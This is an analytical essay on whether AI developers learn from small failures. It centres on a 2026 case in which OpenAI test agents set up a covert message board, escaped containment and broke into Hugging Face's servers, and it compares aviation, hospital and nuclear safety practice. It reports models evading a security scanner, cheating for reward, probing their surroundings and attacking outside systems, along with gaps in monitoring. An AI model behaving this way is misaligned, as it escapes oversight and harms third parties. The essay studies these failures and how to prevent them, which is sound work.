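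A company may also catch more of its errors because its models have improved, even if it has learned little from earlier failures. Anthropic gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the forgetting bug once it could see all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic promised to have more staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public, to run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. Obvious faults are easier to handle, because engineers can see from an error message that something has failed, whereas a slightly worse answer looks like any other answer. When requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began returning errors in November 2026, the company announced a fix six minutes after its first public notice, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

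### How far outsiders can tell

Press coverage is a poor guide to what companies learned. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry. They used a language model to extract the responses reported in the articles, and classified 6,893 of the entries.

Popchanovska and colleagues started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk and added four categories that it lacked: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. These four categories account for about 40 per cent of the responses to AI failures that they labelled. They argue that denial can prolong harm because it delays the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need.

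They also warn that their taxonomy records what articles reported, not whether the company carried out a response or whether it reduced harm or prevented a recurrence. Each entry also relies on a single article, which can't cover later events. For example, an article from the week of Grok's "white genocide" posts would list three sensible safeguards but could not mention what happened in July.

Outsiders can be fairly confident that a fix was a patch if the same weakness returns, as it did with Grok's prompt in May 2025, or if the fix only changes who can reach the fault or under what conditions. Microsoft's cap on conversations and the restriction of Grok's image tool to paying users were patches of the second kind. The fix to Gemini's pictures of people is harder to classify, because either a good patch or a better testing process could explain why no prominent repeat followed.

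Capacity is harder to see from outside. OpenAI's decision to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch looks like the most promising change in these cases, because it could catch faults that nobody has identified yet. But the public rarely learns which launches a company held back or whose doubts it listened to. Anthropic seems to have some capacity to diagnose faults in its infrastructure but much less to notice a gradual decline in quality.

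Comparisons between companies also favour those that disclose less. Outsiders know that Anthropic's workaround hid a deeper bug, and that OpenAI overruled its testers, only because the companies admitted it. In its public explanations, xAI mostly identified a bad instruction and said little about why nobody had caught it, which gives outsiders less to criticise but also less to learn from.

The audits promised to Canada's privacy commissioner could provide better evidence than any of these accounts, because someone outside the company would check whether the safeguards work. But even a good result would mainly concern sexualised images, and xAI's four failures in a year were of at least three kinds.

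## Did earlier incidents at OpenAI prepare it for the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) OpenAI staff had seen similar but smaller failures for about two months beforehand. The company later published a detailed timeline, so outsiders can compare what staff saw with what they did about it.

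### A lesson already learned

On 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it published its account of the long-running experimental model that had posted results to a public code repository against instructions. OpenAI also described a second failure, in which each step could look acceptable on its own. The model saw that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model evaded the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

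OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that can stop a session and ask the user to look at it more closely. During replays, the new safeguards missed some minor cases. In one of them, the model tried and failed to get into other OpenAI employees' machines.

OpenAI also found that when a model did better on the tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in actual use. This is consistent with the tests capturing something general, although OpenAI gave no figures.

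OpenAI could not fully undo even this small incident. Other people saw the method before OpenAI closed the repository entry, and six later record-setting submissions cited it. Nobody was hurt, because the secret was only a better way to train a small model.

OpenAI restored limited access to the model several weeks before 20 July, so the new safeguards were probably already running when the break-in began on 8 July. But they protected staff using the model for work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI was not running its monitors on that test.

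### Three warnings in six weeks

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent could not reach a file it needed. It used an internal service for supplying software packages to leave a note asking other agents for the file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but others found the notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May some agents had also found a way onto the internet. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

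| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that the leaders of the July response knew about |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the message board and moving through the network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage of the service, then signs that agents had taken control of it | Took it offline, closed the known weaknesses, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
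| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the service's credentials | Began stopping the tests that day and blocked them entirely the next |

The July repair was competent but incomplete. Agents' first three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, but early on 8 July, less than two days after the service came back, agents got through by another route. Later that day they set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories.

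The repair was therefore a patch that closed particular weaknesses in the software, but the agents still tended to look for a way out whenever they were stuck. That tendency caused both the trouble in May and the break-in, so the break-in was a recurrence even though the agents used a different weakness.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement only on 20 July, after investigating an alert from 19 July. By then, more than eight days had passed since the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

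OpenAI responded more firmly on 19 July than it had to earlier incidents, but not especially fast. About five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### Why the May observation went no further

In a brief explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have made it respond sooner, and says it is still reviewing how staff handled them.

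The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. This omission makes the case much harder to learn from, because the team that saw the messages in May may have thought them harmless, told the wrong people or told nobody, and each of these would need a different remedy.

The timeline shows that the problem went beyond one team failing to report what it knew. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before the July response began. The information had reached on-call security staff but still had not reached their leaders.

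One likely reason is that no one's job covered the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising a problem may take experts from several teams. A researcher might see notes between agents as an oddity of training. A security engineer who traces suspicious traffic to a hacking test has an innocent explanation, because the test is meant to produce such traffic. Letting the test continue could also be an early sign of normalisation of deviance, but one decision by on-call staff is weak evidence of a gradual change in standards.

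On 29 September, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article, which Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

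The reporters saw the messages, so there is little doubt about the warning. The employees, who spoke anonymously, claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response. OpenAI itself has confirmed that its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the break-in, which supports the employees' main concern.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that it had slowed some development work and needed to improve faster, according to a Chinese summary of the article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He did not dispute in this reply that the two employees sent their warning.

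The emails suggest a different kind of failure from the lost observation in May. Clearer reporting rules should help when a warning never reaches the right person, but if executives receive a warning and decide that the schedule matters more, better reporting would only get the next warning to them sooner.

### From a security fault to misalignment

In early July, OpenAI treated the outage as a security incident, so it looked for vulnerable software and exposed credentials. After the break-in, it instead diagnosed misalignment, meaning that the models were acting in ways their developers did not intend. It named four patterns: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

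The hacking test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

The same cause was visible in May. The agent that left the first note could not finish its task without the missing file. Four days earlier, another agent had tried to reach the internet because its spreadsheet task depended on documents it could not open. In the earlier formula, *s*, the share of major risk whose causes also appear in small failures, was high in this case. OpenAI's early repairs targeted the software, so they removed little of that risk and *f* was low.

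Waiting also created a problem that has no close parallel in most research on organisations, because training strengthens whatever earns a model a reward. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by probing the systems around them, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the break-in. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply too. The agents that set up the new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was active.

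The small failures may therefore have made the large one more likely. A hospital that doesn't learn from an incident usually stays about as dangerous as it was, but at OpenAI, training could strengthen the behaviour every week that nobody corrected it. OpenAI writes that the rewards may have contributed to what the model later did.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

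METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the scoring system would also check whether they had obtained them honestly. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the reason for the attack.

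The investigation provides little evidence about whether OpenAI learned from its earlier failures. It did not cover the incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. METR also disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Most public information about how staff handled the warnings still comes from OpenAI and from employees who spoke to reporters.

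### Pauses and new rules

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It then paused some other training for two weeks. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the work had come at significant cost and delayed its research. If it had only wanted to look responsible, it could have chosen a less disruptive response.

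On 26 August OpenAI set out new rules that require automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong, and they could not have. NASA had made the opposite change before the Challenger disaster.

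OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These changes address causes that the July repair did not, and they might prevent failures very different from the break-in.

The reforms are more convincing than the early evidence that they work. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so the result has the same weakness as the earlier replays. An extra day's notice also might not have changed much, since security staff had known about the message board for two weeks without treating it as dangerous.

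OpenAI also reran the hacking test with the standing instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. That is encouraging, but it also means the company already had an effective safeguard and had not used it where it was most needed.

OpenAI left some safeguards off because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a filter that blocks hacking would have lowered their scores. That does not explain the missing monitors, because a monitor can watch for an escape without affecting them.

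OpenAI is tightening containment too. According to its technical report, high-risk workloads can no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service, and other research work gets live internet access only case by case. The company is also developing ways to have its own models test these barriers regularly, and tools to let staff halt a type of test across the whole company at once.

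Faster ways of stopping a test may matter less than they seem to, because a quicker off switch helps only once somebody has decided to use it. On 19 July, most of the delay probably came from working out what the alert meant, and the 30-minute rule addresses that stage.

By the end of September OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Giving up a release is costly for a company whose executives had earlier put the release schedule ahead of employees' worries. But neither decision shows whether the new controls would contain a model that tried to escape.

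### Did the small failures help?

The case for OpenAI is that it learned from its long-running model. It paused access, found causes that went beyond that incident, and built safeguards that seem to have worked where it used them. It also reacted more strongly to the message board with each warning. And it could draw on monitoring methods it was already developing before the break-in, which must have helped it introduce the August reforms faster.

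The case against is that these lessons did not reach the people running the hacking tests. By early July OpenAI knew that a persistent model would look for ways out of a restricted environment, and that reviewing whole sequences of actions could catch it. It then gave persistent models hundreds of tasks that no model had solved, turned off the usual safeguards and did not run its monitors. OpenAI completed all but the last of the six steps for carrying a lesson from a mishap to a new case with its experimental model. With the message board, it repeatedly noticed the problem but misinterpreted it.

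The second view fits the prevention claim better. The precursors shared a cause with the break-in, and staff saw them weeks in advance. Conditions for learning from small failures could hardly be more favourable, yet the break-in still happened. The precursors may have prevented other incidents that nobody will ever hear about.

The claim about response has slightly more support. OpenAI's reactions grew stronger over time, but each warning was also more serious than the last, so a company that had learned nothing might have reacted in much the same way. The clearest changes, the pauses in training and the 30-minute rule, came only after the break-in. This suggests that OpenAI learned more from the large failure than from the small ones, much as Madsen and Desai reported for rocket launches.

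A single case can't settle how often small failures help. People also study this one because it ended badly, while a company that stops an incident early may never publish a 38-page report on it. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems but did not cause the kind of harm that people fear most from advanced AI, so the break-in may itself become a lesson for handling a larger incident.

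### What publicity added

The case is also a better test of small failures than of *public* ones. The public did not know about the message board in May or June. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives first described those events in August, at a security conference in Las Vegas. OpenAI therefore faced no embarrassment, customer questions or regulatory pressure over the early warnings, all of which might have made it take them more seriously.

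OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own hacking tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). It examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, about one in every 47,000 runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In one, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

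Anthropic already had these records. It found the incidents because another company's failure gave it a reason to search, just as railroads seem to have learned from one another's accidents. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case. Either the first search had missed it or the problem had continued.

The incidents at the two companies had different immediate causes. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. In the cases that Anthropic later assessed, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected. A fix for OpenAI's software would not have helped Anthropic, but the broader lesson, to check whether supposedly sealed tests really are sealed, was still useful.

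According to 杨's summary of the Times article, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. It is less clear whether either company found its incidents through a search like Anthropic's.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR will be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This access should make it easier to find out whether there were earlier warnings and how staff interpreted them.

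## Under what conditions does a mishap become practice for something worse?

OpenAI had many small failures to learn from before the Hugging Face break-in, and it already had monitors that could have helped. But some warnings never reached the leaders of its response, and another reached executives who put the release schedule first. Dahlin and colleagues separate these problems by grouping the research on learning from failure into three categories. *Opportunity* means having information about failures and time to analyse it. *Motivation* is the willingness to spend attention and money on that work, and *ability* is the skill to find causes and change how the organisation works.

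Some theorists think the three factors multiply, so that an organisation completely lacking one of them would learn nothing. Dahlin and colleagues found no study that had tested more than two together, so nobody knows whether this is right. Separating the three is still useful, because a remedy for one problem can leave the others unsolved.

More failures do not always mean more opportunity to learn. Over about 25 years, the risk of dying in a car accident in the United States halved and the risk of train accidents fell by 70 per cent, while hospitals made little or no progress despite having many errors to study. Dahlin and colleagues think that "noise" may help explain such differences. A patient can die after flawless surgery or recover after careless surgery, so the result is weak evidence of how well the staff worked. AI developers have a similar difficulty with gradual faults. Anthropic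 twice struggled to distinguish complaints about a real decline in Claude from the usual variation in feedback.

### Getting reports to people who can act

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. An unclear chart and confusing air traffic terminology had misled the crew. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

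The United pilots reported their near miss through the airline's new anonymous programme, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). United warned its other pilots, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also heard about the problem. But nobody had an established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The crash led the FAA to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can report unsafe events, including their own mistakes. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system protects them:

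- Reports go to NASA, which has no role in punishing pilots.
- Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so only the reporter has proof of who filed the report.
- NASA deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
- The FAA may not use the reports to take action against anyone.

The FAA may still learn of a violation another way, such as from radar. It can then record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA had found no other violation in the previous five years. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

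By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Experts have to read every report to find the few that need urgent action. NASA says the system has contributed to several safety rules, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

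People also cannot report what they never notice. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, discusses Carl Macrae's study of airline safety investigators and gives the example of a controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs. The controller might come close to causing a disaster without realising it or leaving any trace. AI developers have an advantage because they can keep records of what their models did and search them later, which is how Anthropic found its models' break-ins.

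Fear of blame is a common reason for staying silent. In *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, Edmondson (2011) describes asking executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent. When she asked what share their organisations treated as blameworthy, they said 70 to 90 per cent. These are executives' guesses, but the gap is very large. If 4 failures in 100 deserve blame and 80 receive it, at least 76 are blamed unjustly, and employees have good reason to hide their mistakes.

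Blame can also end an investigation too early. Dahlin and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents. Investigators had blamed operators for 70 to 80 per cent of the accidents, but a re-examination found that operators had caused only 30 to 40 per cent.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, which lets employees share confidential information with outside investigators, somewhat resembles the aviation system, but it covers only one investigation at one company. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents help only partly, because many useful warnings look minor. For example, an engineer who accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet and notices before anything happens may have had the AI equivalent of United's near miss.

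### What publicity adds

Public attention can make a company care about a failure it would otherwise ignore. Dahlin and colleagues describe two studies by Vinit Desai. In one study, railroads whose accidents received more press coverage invested more in safety, such as by laying new track. In the other, air traffic control organisations learned *less* from earlier near misses when the press gave near misses more coverage.

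Dahlin and colleagues suggest that outsiders see an aviation near miss as almost a catastrophe, while insiders see a success because somebody caught the error. If so, publicity may be most useful when a company already accepts that something went wrong. A developer whose safeguards stopped a dangerous model might respond to alarming headlines by defending its record instead of asking why the model got so far.

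Publicity also lets other companies learn. Kim and Miner found that banks learned more from other banks' near failures than from their actual failures. Banks that survived could show others how they had recovered, whereas failed banks disappeared. A public account of an AI mishap should therefore be more useful if it explains how staff found and contained the problem. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in helped even before the company had explained much, because it gave Anthropic a reason to check its own tests.

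However, companies worry that a frank account will help people sue them. The University of Michigan's health system tested a similar fear in 2001, when it began looking for its own medical errors, telling patients about them, and offering compensation when it was at fault. Harvard Gazette's *Early action on medical errors cuts claims costs* (2010) reports that researchers compared claims from 1995 to 2007 and found that new claims and lawsuits fell after the change, as did costs and the time it took to resolve claims.

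*Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) covered a single health system, so something other than disclosure may have caused part of the decline. But the result is hard to reconcile with the fear that admitting errors must lead to many more lawsuits.

Some evidence on learning, as well as on lawsuits, comes from a hospital system in Chicago. *The "Seven Pillars" response to patient safety incidents* (Lambert, Centomani and Smith, 2016) found that after the system introduced a similar programme, staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports and the number of claims halved. In the programme's first two years, more than 2,000 reports led to over 100 investigations and nearly 200 specific improvements, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *More hospitals begin to apply lessons from seven pillars process*.

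It is unclear whether patients became safer. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviewed 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, including disclosure programmes, and none had measured deaths or illness. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that investigations focused on safety expose more risks than those focused on a lawsuit. This is plausible, but they advocate the programmes. Even supporters find the principle hard to follow. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that people who make a mistake tend to minimise it and hope it will go away.

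These hospitals told the patients they had harmed, which is different from telling the press. One fault in an AI system may also harm thousands of people, so offering compensation could cost its developer far more. The hospital evidence weakens the case for secrecy, but it does not show that public embarrassment makes anyone safer.

Publicity can also draw effort towards what the public can see. If Virginia's allegations about Grok are right, X restricted image generation where the scandal was most visible and left other routes open. Publicity is probably more likely to get a company to start fixing a problem than to make it look for the underlying cause.

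### Strong and weak fixes

A company that wants to fix a problem still has to choose a remedy that will work. Patient-safety investigators rank remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The table gives typical hospital examples and extends the ranking to AI.

| Strength | In a hospital | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reminders, retraining, a new written policy | Telling staff to be careful, or adding a line to a model's prompt |
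| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, fewer distractions | A new test before launch, or a monitor that flags suspicious actions |
| Strong | Removing the hazard, or redesigning equipment so that the error is impossible | Running a dangerous test on machines with no connection to the internet |

For example, undiluted potassium chloride can stop a patient's heart if a nurse injects it by mistake. A hospital could put warning labels on the vials, but a tired nurse may overlook a label. It is safer to keep the vials off ordinary wards and have the pharmacy supply the drug already diluted.

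The ranking rests more on engineering experience than on controlled trials, and it reflects how reliably a fix works rather than how many kinds of error it prevents. Removing potassium chloride is a strong fix because it prevents one deadly error almost completely, but it does not prevent errors with other drugs. A weaker fix, such as letting doubts about a model's behaviour block its launch, could catch many different faults.

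AI also complicates the ranking because a capable agent may look for a way around a barrier, whereas a vial locked in the pharmacy stays there. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, agents failed three times to reach the internet and then found another route. Developers may therefore need both a strong barrier and a monitor for attempts to get past it.

### Carelessness and ignorance

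Companies seem to learn more when a failure reveals something they did not know. *Learning from Failures*, co-written by the business scholars Gopesh Anand and Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee, examined 7,984 recalls by 108 US makers of drugs and medical devices between 2000 and 2016. It used the text of the recall documents to separate faults in a product's design from faults in how the company made it. The design faults mostly came from gaps in knowledge, and the manufacturing faults mostly came from slip-ups (Gies College of Business, 2024).

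Companies learned more from design faults than from slip-ups, especially if they held more patents or spent more on research. Gaskell, in *How We Learn From Failure Defines Innovation*, quotes the researchers' two possible explanations: slip-ups may not push companies enough to change, or they may be harder to reduce. A company that already has the right rule gains little by writing it again, and has to find out why people did not follow it.

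This is encouraging for faults such as ChatGPT's sycophancy, where OpenAI found that a training signal it had thought helpful was harmful. AI companies also do a lot of research, which should help them with such surprises. But several important AI failures look more like slips. OpenAI knew how to monitor its agents but didn't during the hacking test, and Anthropic left a supposedly sealed test connected to the internet. The study suggests that companies are less likely to learn from mistakes like these, even though the remedies seem obvious.

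The comparison depends on how well the documents show the cause of each recall. It also relates earlier recalls to later ones, so Bennett and Snyder's warning about false signs of learning may apply.

### Why software teams forget

*Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten engineers who write spacecraft software at a national space research centre that supports about 15 missions. All ten said they kept facing the same types of problem, and none described a formal process for drawing lessons from failures, though one would expect engineers in this field to be good at learning from them.

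The most senior engineer recalled a project manager who rang, close to tears, because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised a fault his team had fixed three months earlier. That scare led to a new test process, but the researchers found few such cases. Engineers usually discussed problems over coffee or asked the senior engineer.

The engineers had tools for keeping lessons, including a wiki and two questionnaires, but rarely used them. Notes were scattered across several systems, and six of the ten said knowledge left with departing staff. All of them blamed a lack of time. One admitted this was "a bad excuse", since learning from failures would save time.

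Some also contrasted their work with that of the hardware teams. A mistake in a physical part is expensive to correct, so those teams study failures more carefully, whereas a programmer can often send an update. Similarly, AI developers can often change a prompt or restore an old model within hours. Quick fixes limit the harm from a mishap, but they also remove much of the pressure to find its cause.

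The study is small, and two of the ten engineers were co-authors who helped choose the others. Those two took no part in analysing the interviews, and five engineers from other industries gave similar accounts. The study shows in some detail how software teams lose lessons, but not how common the problem is.

Dahlin and colleagues conclude that error rates can always creep back up unless an organisation builds the lesson into its equipment or routines. An AI developer could do this by requiring every new model to pass an automatic test, so that the lesson does not depend on anyone remembering the mishap.

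### Reviewing what happened

Team debriefs have better evidence behind them than most ways of learning from failure. The US Army has used them for decades as "after-action reviews". *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants. It counted a discussion as a debrief only if it involved participants actively, aimed to improve rather than judge, covered specific events, and drew on more than one source of information.

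Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, which the researchers describe as about 25 per cent. If performance follows a bell curve, an average team that debriefs would do better than about three-quarters of teams that do not. The benefit was about the same for individuals and teams, and in simulations and real work.

Australian Catholic University rates this evidence as modest in quality because the studies varied in rigour and their results differed widely. The studies also mostly measured performance on fairly ordinary tasks. Getting better at a task it has just practised may not help a team handle a failure it has never seen.

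Developers can hold debriefs even when nothing has gone wrong. In an experiment that Dahlin and colleagues describe, people who had just succeeded at a task improved most when they reviewed what they had done badly. Such reviews could help developers learn from near misses, which people otherwise tend to count as successes. A company could ask the same questions after a smooth launch as after a bad one, including which safeguards it never had to use.

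### How the nuclear industry shared its warnings

The US nuclear industry also failed to pass a warning to the people who needed it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence partly melted the core at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The manufacturer's engineers had recognised the danger after the first event, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

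The power companies responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It collects reports of events at all US nuclear plants, works out which ones matter elsewhere, and tells the other plants. It also sends inspection teams that include staff from other companies, and grades each plant. The grades go to chief executives and can affect what a plant pays for insurance.

This arrangement meets all three of Dahlin's conditions. Shared reports provide opportunity, visiting experts add ability, and grades and insurance costs provide motivation. The companies also knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Much of the institute's work is confidential, so the pressure comes largely from peers and insurers rather than the press.

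Sharing information is simpler when one company runs all the plants. Edmondson describes how Électricité de France, which runs the French nuclear plants, investigates anything even slightly unusual at one plant and tells all the others.

American plants had fewer serious events in the decades after Three Mile Island, but regulation also became stricter, so it is hard to say how much the institute contributed. Sharing did not always work, either. The industry had known about corrosion from leaking acid for years when, in 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the 1977 warning had occurred, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

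AI companies would find such an arrangement harder to copy. American power companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a full account of a mishap may reveal how a company trains its models. But they share the fear that one company's disaster would bring restrictions on all of them.

### Can drills replace real failures?

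An organisation that waits for real emergencies will not get much practice. Suppose a developer has one severe alert a year and the people who handle alerts stay in the job for two years. Each person will handle about two before leaving. A monthly drill would also give each of them 24 rehearsals without harming anyone.

Google has run company-wide disaster exercises since 2006. Staff disable real systems, or pretend an earthquake has cut off headquarters, to see whether their colleagues can keep services running. The organisers are ready to stop an exercise if it threatens to harm customers. The exercises test whether people know whom to call and whether the backup plans work, which no one can tell from reading the plans.

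Training experiments give some reason to think that practice can help with new problems. Dahlin and colleagues describe a study in which Keith and Frese compared training that taught people to avoid errors with training that let them make errors and learn from them. People in the second group were better at solving new problems, partly because they controlled their emotions better and thought more about what they were doing. This evidence bears more directly on capacity than most evidence on learning from failure, although a training exercise is much simpler than an emergency at an AI company.

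Drills would suit OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts. The company could send a realistic false alert without warning and time the response.

At Toyota, a worker who spots even a possible problem on the assembly line pulls a cord, and production stops unless the team can solve the problem in under a minute, according to Edmondson. Using the cord for small problems gives workers practice at stopping the line for larger ones. OpenAI's rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so its staff may seldom use it.

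The main weakness of drills is that somebody has to think of the scenario. Google can rehearse the loss of a data centre because everyone knows data centres fail. Before May 2026, few people would have planned a drill in which agents turned a software service into a secret message board. Real mishaps reveal dangers nobody had imagined, and drills can then give many people practice in handling them. Drills could probably replace most real failures as practice in responding, but they are much worse at revealing unknown faults.

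Developers may not always need a mishap to motivate them. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training its next model so that the company could improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, although Anthropic had discovered break-ins by its own models only a few months earlier. The delay gives staff time, which nurses and space engineers lacked. How much they learn depends on whether they use that time to look for weaknesses or just to finish work they had already planned.

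### A checklist

These are the conditions with the most support, and the evidence for each.

| Condition | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff can report mistakes, including their own, without punishment | Fair. Aviation has 50 years of experience, but nobody can count the accidents prevented |
| Warnings reach other teams and companies | Fair. Several disasters followed warnings that did not travel, but cases chosen for their bad endings can't show how often sharing works |
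| The company tells the people it harmed what went wrong | Fair for reducing lawsuits, weak for improving safety |
| Staff have time to look for causes | Fair. Nurses and software engineers describe the same obstacle, but the studies are small |
| Fixes remove the hazard instead of relying on memory | Fair for preventing repeats, weak for preventing new kinds of failure |
| Teams hold debriefs that do not assign blame | Good for ordinary performance, weak for rare emergencies |
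| Lessons become part of equipment or routine | Fair. Drug companies and space engineers both lost lessons over time |
| Staff rehearse emergencies | Fair for skills in general, untested for major AI failures |

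## Will lessons from today's models hold for more capable ones?

Airlines have flown versions of the Boeing 737 since 1968. Because planes change slowly, what an airline learns about how a part wears can stay useful for decades. AI developers replace their systems far more often. Anthropic went from Claude 4 to Claude Fable 5.2 in about 18 months, with several models in between.

Some lessons stop applying when models are replaced quickly. Staff may spend months learning how a model behaves and then retire it. Instructions that restrained it may not work on its replacement, which also starts with no accumulated use. But a developer can build a lesson into the next model's training, whereas an airline can't rebuild its fleet after every incident.

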